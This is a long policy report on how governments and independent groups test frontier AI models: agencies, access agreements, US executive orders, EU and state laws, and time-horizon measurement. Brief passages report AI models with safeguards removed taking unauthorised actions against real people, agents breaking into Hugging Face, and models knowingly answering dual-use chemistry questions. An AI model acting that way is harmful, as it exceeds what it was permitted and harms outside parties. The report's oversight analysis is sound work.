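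The NSA may be the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for advanced hacking and code-breaking. VandeHei makes this claim about testing top models in general, which goes too far, because CAISI has tested frontier models and the Energy Department's laboratories know far more than the NSA about nuclear weapons. The NSA also has no special expertise in how chatbots affect consumers or in whether a model treats groups of people fairly.

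Secrecy is the main drawback. When the administration holds back a model without explanation, outside researchers cannot check whether the test was sound, and rival companies cannot tell whether they would face the same standard. Errors may therefore last longer. One sign of failure would be a series of unexplained decisions that the agency later reverses. VandeHei himself considered the handling of encryption "smart, proactive thinking", but nobody without clearance can examine the other cases.

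As a spy agency, the NSA can also use the models itself, so it may be reluctant to tell a developer about a weakness it could exploit. Its own access to the models is not guaranteed either. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute involving the company (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A procurement dispute can therefore affect an agency that is also supposed to monitor the technology.

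### A regulator with a scientific service

The European Union combined monitoring with enforcement. The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the rules. It can act on its findings without another agency's agreement, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do.

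Much of the science comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, which advises on policy but does not enforce law. This arrangement has a precedent in the centre the JRC opened in Seville in 2023, whose data scientists help the Commission examine the algorithms of large online platforms. Dividing the work this way lets the regulator use permanent scientific staff who also work on other subjects. It also partly separates the people who design a test from those who decide on a penalty, though both groups work for the Commission. The AI Act adds an outside check, a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

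Hiring is harder. In 2024 the office recruited many of its technology specialists on fixed-term contracts and EU pay scales, which are more attractive to lawyers than to engineers with offers from AI companies. It has bought in some of the missing skills, inviting bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The other weakness is limited access to secrets. The EU has no signals intelligence agency. The JRC has laboratories that handle nuclear material and support inspections, but France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, and it doesn't share their designs. The AI Office therefore has to rely on member states or on companies' own tests for the most serious questions.

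A regulator may also hear less from companies in private. An engineer who knows that their remarks could become evidence in an investigation will probably say less than one talking to NIST. Governments can detect this by comparing what a company tells each of them about the same model.

### A consortium, and six other countries

In January 2025, France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, without setting up a new legal body. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and a government team of data scientists that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly.

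Setting up the consortium was quick and cheap because the experts already had jobs, laboratories and, where necessary, clearance. The testing laboratory can contribute experience in certification, while the cybersecurity agency contributes knowledge of real attacks. But each member has its own budget and priorities. When two members want the same engineers, a member's older duties may take priority over AI testing, and no single director is responsible for a late result. A government that chooses a consortium should therefore give one member authority to set a joint work plan, and watch for subjects that each member assumes another is covering.

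Most other governments have also attached the work to something that already existed.

| Country | Body | Start | Host or structure at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, with several ministries involved |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory |
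| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | The industry ministry, with research through the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR; C$50 million over five years |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | A hub under the electronics and IT ministry's AI programme, with universities and other partners |
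| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | A network of universities, laboratories and state-linked research institutes |

None of the six chose a security agency as host. Singapore chose a university and South Korea chose a laboratory, which made it easier to find researchers and put the programmes at some distance from ministers. China's association mainly gives Chinese experts a joint voice abroad, and it is less clear that it runs a testing programme comparable to the British one. Canada's budget, about C$10 million a year, is even smaller than CAISI's. A country with that budget cannot test every important model in depth, so it has to specialise or rely on partners' results.

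### National laboratories

A testing body cannot get every kind of expertise just by hiring, and nuclear weapons are an example. Under US law, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person worked it out alone. If an AI company wants to check whether its model's answers reveal part of a design, its staff may not know the right answer, and if they did, they could not lawfully write it down in an ordinary office.

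The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. They have staff with security clearances, and buildings and computers approved for secret work. Some also have relevant skills in chemistry. Lawrence Livermore, for example, is among the laboratories that the international chemical weapons watchdog trusts to analyse samples for traces of these weapons.

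The Biden administration gave the Energy Department a formal role in AI testing in October 2023, when the president ordered it to develop ways to find out whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 divided the classified work, with the department leading on nuclear and radiological risk and the NSA on cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

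In November 2024 CAISI launched a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to bring these agencies together. Its members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and included the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. CAISI would organise the work and deal with the companies, while specialists elsewhere would judge the dangerous answers. This was a sensible way to make up for NIST's lack of weapons expertise, but it relied on CAISI having enough staff and standing to coordinate much bigger organisations, and CAISI's troubles in 2026 weakened its ability to do so.

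The best-known use of the laboratories' kind of expertise is a project between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories. In 2024 government specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment to see whether the models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones.

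The NNSA could not hand over secrets, so it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could safely share. Anthropic developed and tested the classifier on invented conversations because it did not want to hand over its users' real ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted 96% of the test conversations correctly. Anthropic also began using it on real traffic.

Invented conversations are easier to classify than real ones, and real misuse is extremely rare. If one conversation in a million is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every real case. Anthropic saw some false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and used a second stage of analysis to recognise those conversations as harmless.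 The 96% figure is therefore better evidence that the partners could turn secret knowledge into a usable tool than of how many dangerous users the tool will catch.

National laboratories have drawbacks as hosts for a whole programme. Their staff are expensive, their secure facilities slow down ordinary work, and their weapons experts have no particular skill in studying emotional support or fraud. Most laboratories are also eager users of AI in their own research, and some have partnerships with AI developers. The laboratories are most useful as specialists who answer questions that the main testing body has defined.

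### Independent groups

Three organisations outside government supply data that officials often use.

Epoch AI, the non-profit that keeps the database of models, also runs some tests of its own. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well models carry out long tasks without help, and popularised the time horizon in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index has published yearly figures on research, investment, jobs, policy and public opinion since 2017. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 monitoring proposal, helped lead the index for several years.

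Outside groups such as METR can publish quickly and criticise a government's figures. They also keep collecting data when a new minister loses interest. Their work has mattered more in the United States since CAISI went quiet, because the public would otherwise depend mostly on companies' own results. But they generally lack clearance and cannot demand access, so a company can stop cooperating with METR at any time.

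The funding of Epoch, METR and the AI Index deserves the same scrutiny as a ministry's. Much of Epoch's money has come from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Google and OpenAI have both supported the AI Index.

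Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how company money can cause trouble even when the test is good. OpenAI paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this until after OpenAI announced a high score in December 2024. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open, and withheld a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check results. A government that buys a test should ask who paid for earlier versions and who has seen the answers.

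### Contracting work out

Some work suits an outside supplier. According to Beaumont, participants in a large exercise that UK AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities by attacking AI agents. A government gains little from employing that many attackers permanently. Surveys, software tools and tests that need rare scientific expertise also suit outside suppliers.

The chemistry test that Scale AI made with CAISI is a more mixed example. The two worked under a joint research agreement between government and business. The government chose chemistry as the field, and Scale's experts wrote 600 questions about processes that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67%. According to FedScoop, models often recognised that a question could have a harmful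 use and answered it anyway.

The partners announced their agreement in February 2025 but did not publish this first test until October 2026, so contracting out does not always save time. Scale also sells testing services, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could easily build such tests "over and over again" for other fields, while government should analyse the results and take the decisions. That is the right division of work, but it requires agency staff who can tell a good test from a poor one. An office as small as CAISI risks accepting whatever its supplier offers, and a warning sign would be that it cannot explain a score without calling the supplier.

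Three kinds of work should normally stay inside government: tests that need secret information, the main measurements that officials track from year to year, and the final judgement on what a result means. If a supplier owns the tasks used for those yearly measurements and then raises its price or closes, the government loses both the next result and the comparison with earlier years.

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu proposed a way to use outside experts even on secret tests, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Her proposal addressed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argued that giving the director both jobs weakens the framework, because no outside expert can catch a mistake.

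She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are laboratories that universities or non-profit organisations run for a government sponsor. Her examples are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money and have no stake in which models meet the standard.

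Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu bases this arrangement on the federal scheme for approving cloud computing services, in which independent assessors examine a product and officials decide whether to authorise it. She accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

The proposal deals better with influence from companies than with influence from government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. The NSA itself sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor in that position might catch a technical error but hesitate to tell its main customer that the whole standard is wrong. The Energy Department's laboratories, nearly all of which are also federally funded centres, would be less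 closely tied to the NSA, so they might be better placed to review its cyber standard.

A second team of assessors could also use up much of the time available for testing, because the order asks developers to give the government a model only up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The assessors could avoid this by reviewing the standard and the test methods in advance, then repeating only a sample of the NSA's tests on each new model. If their results differed from the agency's, officials would know before the decision that they needed to look again.

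## Getting access to models and company data

A government can buy access to most AI models as any customer can. To see more than a customer sees, its testers need the developer's agreement or a legal power to demand access. The kind of access they get limits which questions they can answer.

### Levels of access

The shallowest level of access is the public product. Testers open an account, send the model tasks through the company's programming interface (API), and pay the usual price. They learn what customers can get the model to do and how well its safeguards work in ordinary use. But the company can read the test questions, change the model without notice, and suspend an account for repeated questions about nerve agents.

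Some developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Testers can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their questions or alter the model. They can also study its internal workings and retrain it to stop refusing requests. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way, without needing an agreement with the company. However, published weights don't give testers access to the developer's records, and if testers find something dangerous, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

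Early access means testing a closed model before customers get it, usually through a private version of the ordinary interface. This lets the company fix a weakness or postpone the release, and lets officials warn hospitals and banks in advance, though testers could learn almost as much about the model a month later.

The next level of access is a version with reduced safeguards. If a model refuses nine out of ten requests to attack a test network, its low score could mean that it lacks the skill or that it declined to try. With the safeguards off, testers can measure the skill directly, then test the safeguards separately on the ordinary version. This access is riskier than the other levels. After the UK's AI Security Institute turned off important cyber safeguards and gave models internet access, two of them took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to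 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

Internal documents and usage records contain information that testing a model cannot reveal. Documents can show whether the training data included the test questions, and what the company's own tests found. In 2025 OpenAI let METR, the non-profit that measures how well models do long tasks, read GPT-5's normally hidden reasoning, and answered METR's questions about how it had trained the model. METR could then rule out some ways its results might have been misleading. Usage records can show how often people try to misuse a model, but they contain private conversations, so companies guard them closely. When Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the US government, for example, it used invented conversations instead of real ones.

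The deepest level covers models that a company uses only internally, for example to write software or do research. A testing programme that starts when a company plans a release will never reach these models, but they can still cause harm outside the company. Nolan notes that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

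These levels of access don't follow a strict order. Open weights let a team retrain a model, which early access to a closed model usually doesn't allow. A government should decide what it wants to know before it negotiates, because each extra kind of access brings secrecy rules, security burdens or dependence on the company.

### Why governments wanted more access

Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for privileged access in their 2021 proposal. Public access suited their examples, such as biased face recognition, because the harm builds up over years of use, so a government that measures it after release can still act.

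Relying on public access works less well for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is most dangerous in the first weeks after release, before defenders have caught up, so starting tests on release day is too late. As safeguards improved, testing the public product also revealed less about what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Leading developers started publishing less about their models too, which weakened the public evidence that Whittlestone and Clark had relied on.

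Their approach has an advantage over the newer programmes because companies can't easily withdraw the access it relies on. A government that also keeps testing public products and open weights will still have a series of results if its special access ends.

### Voluntary agreements

The US programme obtained its first formal access in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which the institute, now CAISI, would receive major new models before and after their public release. Such memoranda record what both sides intend to do and normally are not legally enforceable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements left out the other frontier developers and did not provide for the public to see how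 the testing went.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, further assessments afterwards, and joint research. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A change of government had already changed the terms of the two older agreements without any new law. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had renegotiated them to match the Commerce secretary's new instructions and President Trump's AI action plan.

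The episode also showed that the agreements gave CAISI little protection inside its own government. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the centre had been instructed to take down its announcement soon after publication, while the White House was working on an executive order about AI.

Meta was still outside the scheme in June. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly pressed the company to submit its models. Public pressure is the main tool a voluntary scheme has against a company that stays out, and it works best on companies that want something from the government.

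Britain started earlier, with less formal arrangements. At the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the British institute early access to their newest models. The government has since signed memoranda with individual companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are explicitly not legally binding.

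Companies have good reasons to cooperate with voluntary testing. They get free testing from specialists, some of whom know secrets the company can't lawfully hold, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the model. A company that expects regulation may also hope that cooperating will lead to milder rules. These benefits are largest for developers that already take safety seriously. A developer that suspects its model would do badly has more to lose from a test, so a voluntary scheme can miss the models that most need testing.

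### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its hacking ability. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a procedure with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They consult the White House and NIST.
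2. The agencies set a threshold on the benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether a model reaches it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer that is still building a model can ask the government whether it qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets.
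5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

Taking part is voluntary, and section 3 also rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model two days before release still complies with the terms. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. The government could use that time for further tests if the company lets it keep its access.

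The definition of a covered model is narrow and would exclude a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if the criteria were too narrow, if major developers declined to take part, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would make those systems a target for spies and criminals.

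The order doesn't mention CAISI, which had been testing frontier models for almost two years, and it includes CAISI's parent, NIST, only as one of the bodies to consult. The United States therefore has two voluntary routes to the same companies, CAISI's agreements and the new procedure. The order doesn't explain how they fit together, so developers may not know which testers to prepare for.

### The August framework

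The administration met its deadline but did not publish the result. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who spoke to reporters, and the fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

By that account, the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present a "national security risk", but it doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which earlier proposals had mostly neglected. That would matter a great deal to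 a company whose engineers use the new model every day. "Employees" could also mean the people handling the model during the review, since the order itself requires protection against insider risks.

The framework exempts models with open weights. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, point out that open models did not yet match the best closed American ones. The government can also download an open model and test it without permission. But it loses early warning, which is most valuable for open weights because they can't be recalled after release. A framework that relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill would have little influence on Chinese developers anyway, as a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

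Some developers of open models dislike the exemption. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. They also had to guess at the rules, because the White House had left most of them out of its briefings. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

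There is a good case for keeping the benchmark's questions secret, because a company could train its model on them and an attacker could learn from them. These reasons don't apply to the definitions, the timetable or the list of agencies involved. A small developer needs those to know whether its next model will face a review, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

Critics also question whether the process is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company strengthened their security. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The Center for American Progress' *The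 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could ignore a request after what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a think tank close to the Democratic Party, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the framework as "de facto" licensing.

Companies now have a strong reason to cooperate, but the June cases are weaker evidence about access for testers, because neither began with a reported refusal to let the government test a model. Export controls don't themselves give testers access to a model. They can stop foreigners from using it, and that threat may persuade a company to cooperate, but officials who use the threat have to be willing to hurt an American company and its customers.

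On 30 September, six companies, including Meta, signed further voluntary White House commitments on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Auditors could in principle see documents and internal models that are never part of the 30-day review. Their access will depend on their contracts, since the commitments have no legal force.

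### The EU's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to information about general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation on matters such as how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will, which can be well before release. They must also test these models for serious risks and report serious incidents.

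If the Commission wants more information, the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. The Commission can then send a formal request stating its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also have a model evaluated to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

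Developers of new models have had to meet the duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fines, only since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, such as most of the rules for high-risk uses, but has kept these dates.

The Act's main limit is that it applies only to models on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission is in a weak position to demand a working copy of a model that a company keeps in California for its own use. A company can also delay a European launch. Apple had not released its new Siri AI in the EU by June 2026 because of a dispute over a different law, the Digital Markets Act, although the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Axios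 that nothing in that law prevented a launch. If developers held back frontier models in the same way, the AI Office would have a legal right to examine them before their European launch only in the few cases where the company had already notified the office.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

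One provision covers models that nobody outside the company can use. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office can't run tests to check the company's conclusions. But an official comparing successive summaries could notice that a company had stopped describing a risk, or that its internal models had become much stronger than its public ones.

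New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Both states also require companies to report serious incidents, and California protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Neither state's law gives officials a general right to test a model. The laws are most useful to a testing body for deciding what to investigate, because a published risk assessment shows what the company measured and what it left out.

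### When a company refuses

| Route | Consequence of refusing | What the government can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI or UK AISI | No legal penalty, but possible loss of goodwill | What testers can find in the released product |
| Executive Order 14409 | No penalty in the order, though officials may use other powers, such as export controls | The same, plus any intelligence the NSA has |
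| EU AI Act | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Documents and model access, if the company gives way or loses in court |
| California law | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for not publishing or reporting | Whatever the company has already disclosed |
| New York law, from 2027 | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Whatever the company has already disclosed |
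| Public product or open weights | A company can close an account but can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded | Capabilities and safeguards after release |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while the fine for a single violation in California would be less than 15 minutes of revenue. The EU is therefore the only one of these governments with a published financial penalty large enough to persuade a reluctant frontier developer to give access.

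Legal powers to demand access are slow to use. A formal request, an incomplete answer, a second request and an appeal could take longer than the model stays at the frontier. These powers work better for documents, which the company has to keep anyway, than for a test in the month before release. They also can't compel helpfulness. An engineer may tell testers which settings get the best performance from a model under a voluntary agreement, but a company under a legal order may supply only the access that the order describes, and the testers may then underestimate the model.

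A government can agree the details of early testing with each company and keep a legal power in reserve for one that refuses or gives misleading answers. The power would probably make the voluntary talks easier even if officials rarely used it, as long as companies believed officials were willing to. The United States has a crude form of this power in its export controls, while UK AISI has no power of its own to demand a model.

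### Too little time and the wrong version

Even a willing company may give testers too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Testers can run automated cyber tests in a few days if they have prepared them beforehand, but a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work can take months. A 30-day review therefore tends to produce better evidence about hacking than about biology.

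Testing an earlier version gives the government more time, but developers keep training and adjusting a model until close to its launch, so the released version may be better or worse than the one the government tested. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular online contest, where it ranked second. The version that Meta released was later ranked about 32nd. Nobody had tampered with the contest's scoring, but developers could learn very little from the high rank about the model they could download.

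Officials at the August briefing encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, according to Axios. Submitting late reduces the risk of testing the wrong version, but it leaves the company less time to fix what the testers find. A company with a launch date and a marketing campaign will also be more reluctant to delay.

It is probably best to test twice before release. The company would supply an early version for the slow studies, then the final one for a short set of repeat tests. After release, the testers would run the same short set on the public product. If the results differed by more than chance could explain, they would ask the company what it had changed. CAISI's agreements already allow tests after release, so this would need little new access. Testers should report each result with the exact version tested, how many days they had and which safeguards were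 on. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a rushed test.

NIST's face recognition tests avoid part of this problem because developers give NIST a program to run on its own computers. Frontier models usually stay on the company's servers, so testers have to trust that the company has connected them to the version it promised. Running the model in a government facility would give testers more control, and the high-security environments in the August framework could be used for this. It would also be expensive, and the government would have to protect the model's weights from theft by foreign intelligence services.

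Dependence on goodwill is harder to detect, because a company rarely announces that it has stopped cooperating. Its models go untested, or testers receive them later and with less information. A testing body could reveal this by publishing a quarterly list of the frontier models companies had released, marking those it had tested before release. A fall in the share tested before release would be an early sign of trouble, as would a series of mild reports on a company after it had threatened to withdraw.

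### Rivalry between governments

In September 2026 UK AISI lost access because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

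Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a set of US organisations, so the institute had no public version in Britain to use instead. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

The American position has some logic, because the country that first sees a model capable of finding flaws in widely used software can repair its own systems first, and each additional tester adds some risk of a leak. But British systems run much of the same software and have the same flaws, so an early discovery by UK AISI could also help American defenders. UK AISI is also larger and better funded than CAISI, and a second team can catch mistakes that the first one misses.

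Waiting a month for access to a new model would do little damage to UK AISI's long-run measurements. At the faster of its two estimates, models' cyber time horizon grows by about 16% in 30 days, which would hardly show on a chart covering several years. The wait would mainly harm preparation, because if British officials first see a model when attackers do, they lose the weeks in which they could have warned hospitals and banks. Having that time to prepare is the main reason for early access.

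On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access without angering Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the request nor its reversal was a published rule, and two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework left open. Washington could therefore make the same request about the next model.

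Britain has only a few ways to protect itself. A law giving UK AISI a right of access would help with companies that want to sell in Britain, but they could not obey both governments if Washington forbade what London required. An agreement between the two governments to test at the same time would address the problem more directly, because the United States could start repairing its systems on the first day without making Britain wait for it to finish. The two institutes already tested models jointly before release in late 2024.

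## Measuring capabilities so that results compare over time

To measure how fast AI is improving, a testing body has to give each new model the same test under the same conditions as earlier models. If the tasks, tools or scoring change between two tests, a higher score may mean only that the test became easier. But frontier models soon pass most of the tasks in a test, so testers have to change it.

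### The procedure

The steps below combine the practices of UK AISI and the non-profit METR.

1. Build a set of tasks, from easy ones to some that no current model can do. Each needs clear instructions and a result that testers can check.
2. Time human experts on the tasks, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model.
3. Fix the tools, instructions and computing budget that every model gets.
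4. Run each task several times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For most results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute ran each task 10 times on each model.
5. Score every attempt by a rule chosen in advance, and read some of the transcripts, the records of what the model did.
6. Publish the uncertainty with the score.
7. Retest older models whenever the tasks, tools, budget or scoring change.

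Timing people is expensive, since having five experts do one 12-hour task takes 60 hours of skilled work. UK AISI has timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its software set that would take a person at least eight hours, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

For its original 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR gave people up to eight hours to complete each task and paid them extra for speed or success. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours instead of two and a half. METR left out people who gave up or got the answer wrong, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they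 are.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look a third too short affects old and new models alike, so it has little effect on the trend. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

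Scoring is simplest when software can check the result, as in many hacking tasks, where the model has to find a short piece of text hidden in the target system. Laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments, have no single correct version, so UK AISI has AI models score each one from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means an essential part is missing. To check the scores, the institute had some of the protocols tried out in a laboratory.

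Testers also have to say how many attempts they allowed. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate can hide software bugs in the test, and that two models with the same pass rate may behave quite differently during the task, both of which transcripts can reveal.

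### Calculating a time horizon

To calculate a model's time horizon, testers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so going from 10 to 20 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours. A computer finds the values of h and b that best fit the results.

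If a model has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and b is 1, it succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. If b were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be an hour. A time horizon therefore means little without its success rate and the kind of task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success on cyber tasks, while METR estimated about two hours at 50% success on software tasks.

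To estimate the doubling time, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fit a straight line. If the best horizon rose from 30 minutes in January to two hours in November, it doubled twice in ten months, so the doubling time is five months.

If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/T</sup> in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and about 5.9 for one of 4.7 months. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours at the slower rate and to about 34 hours at the faster one.

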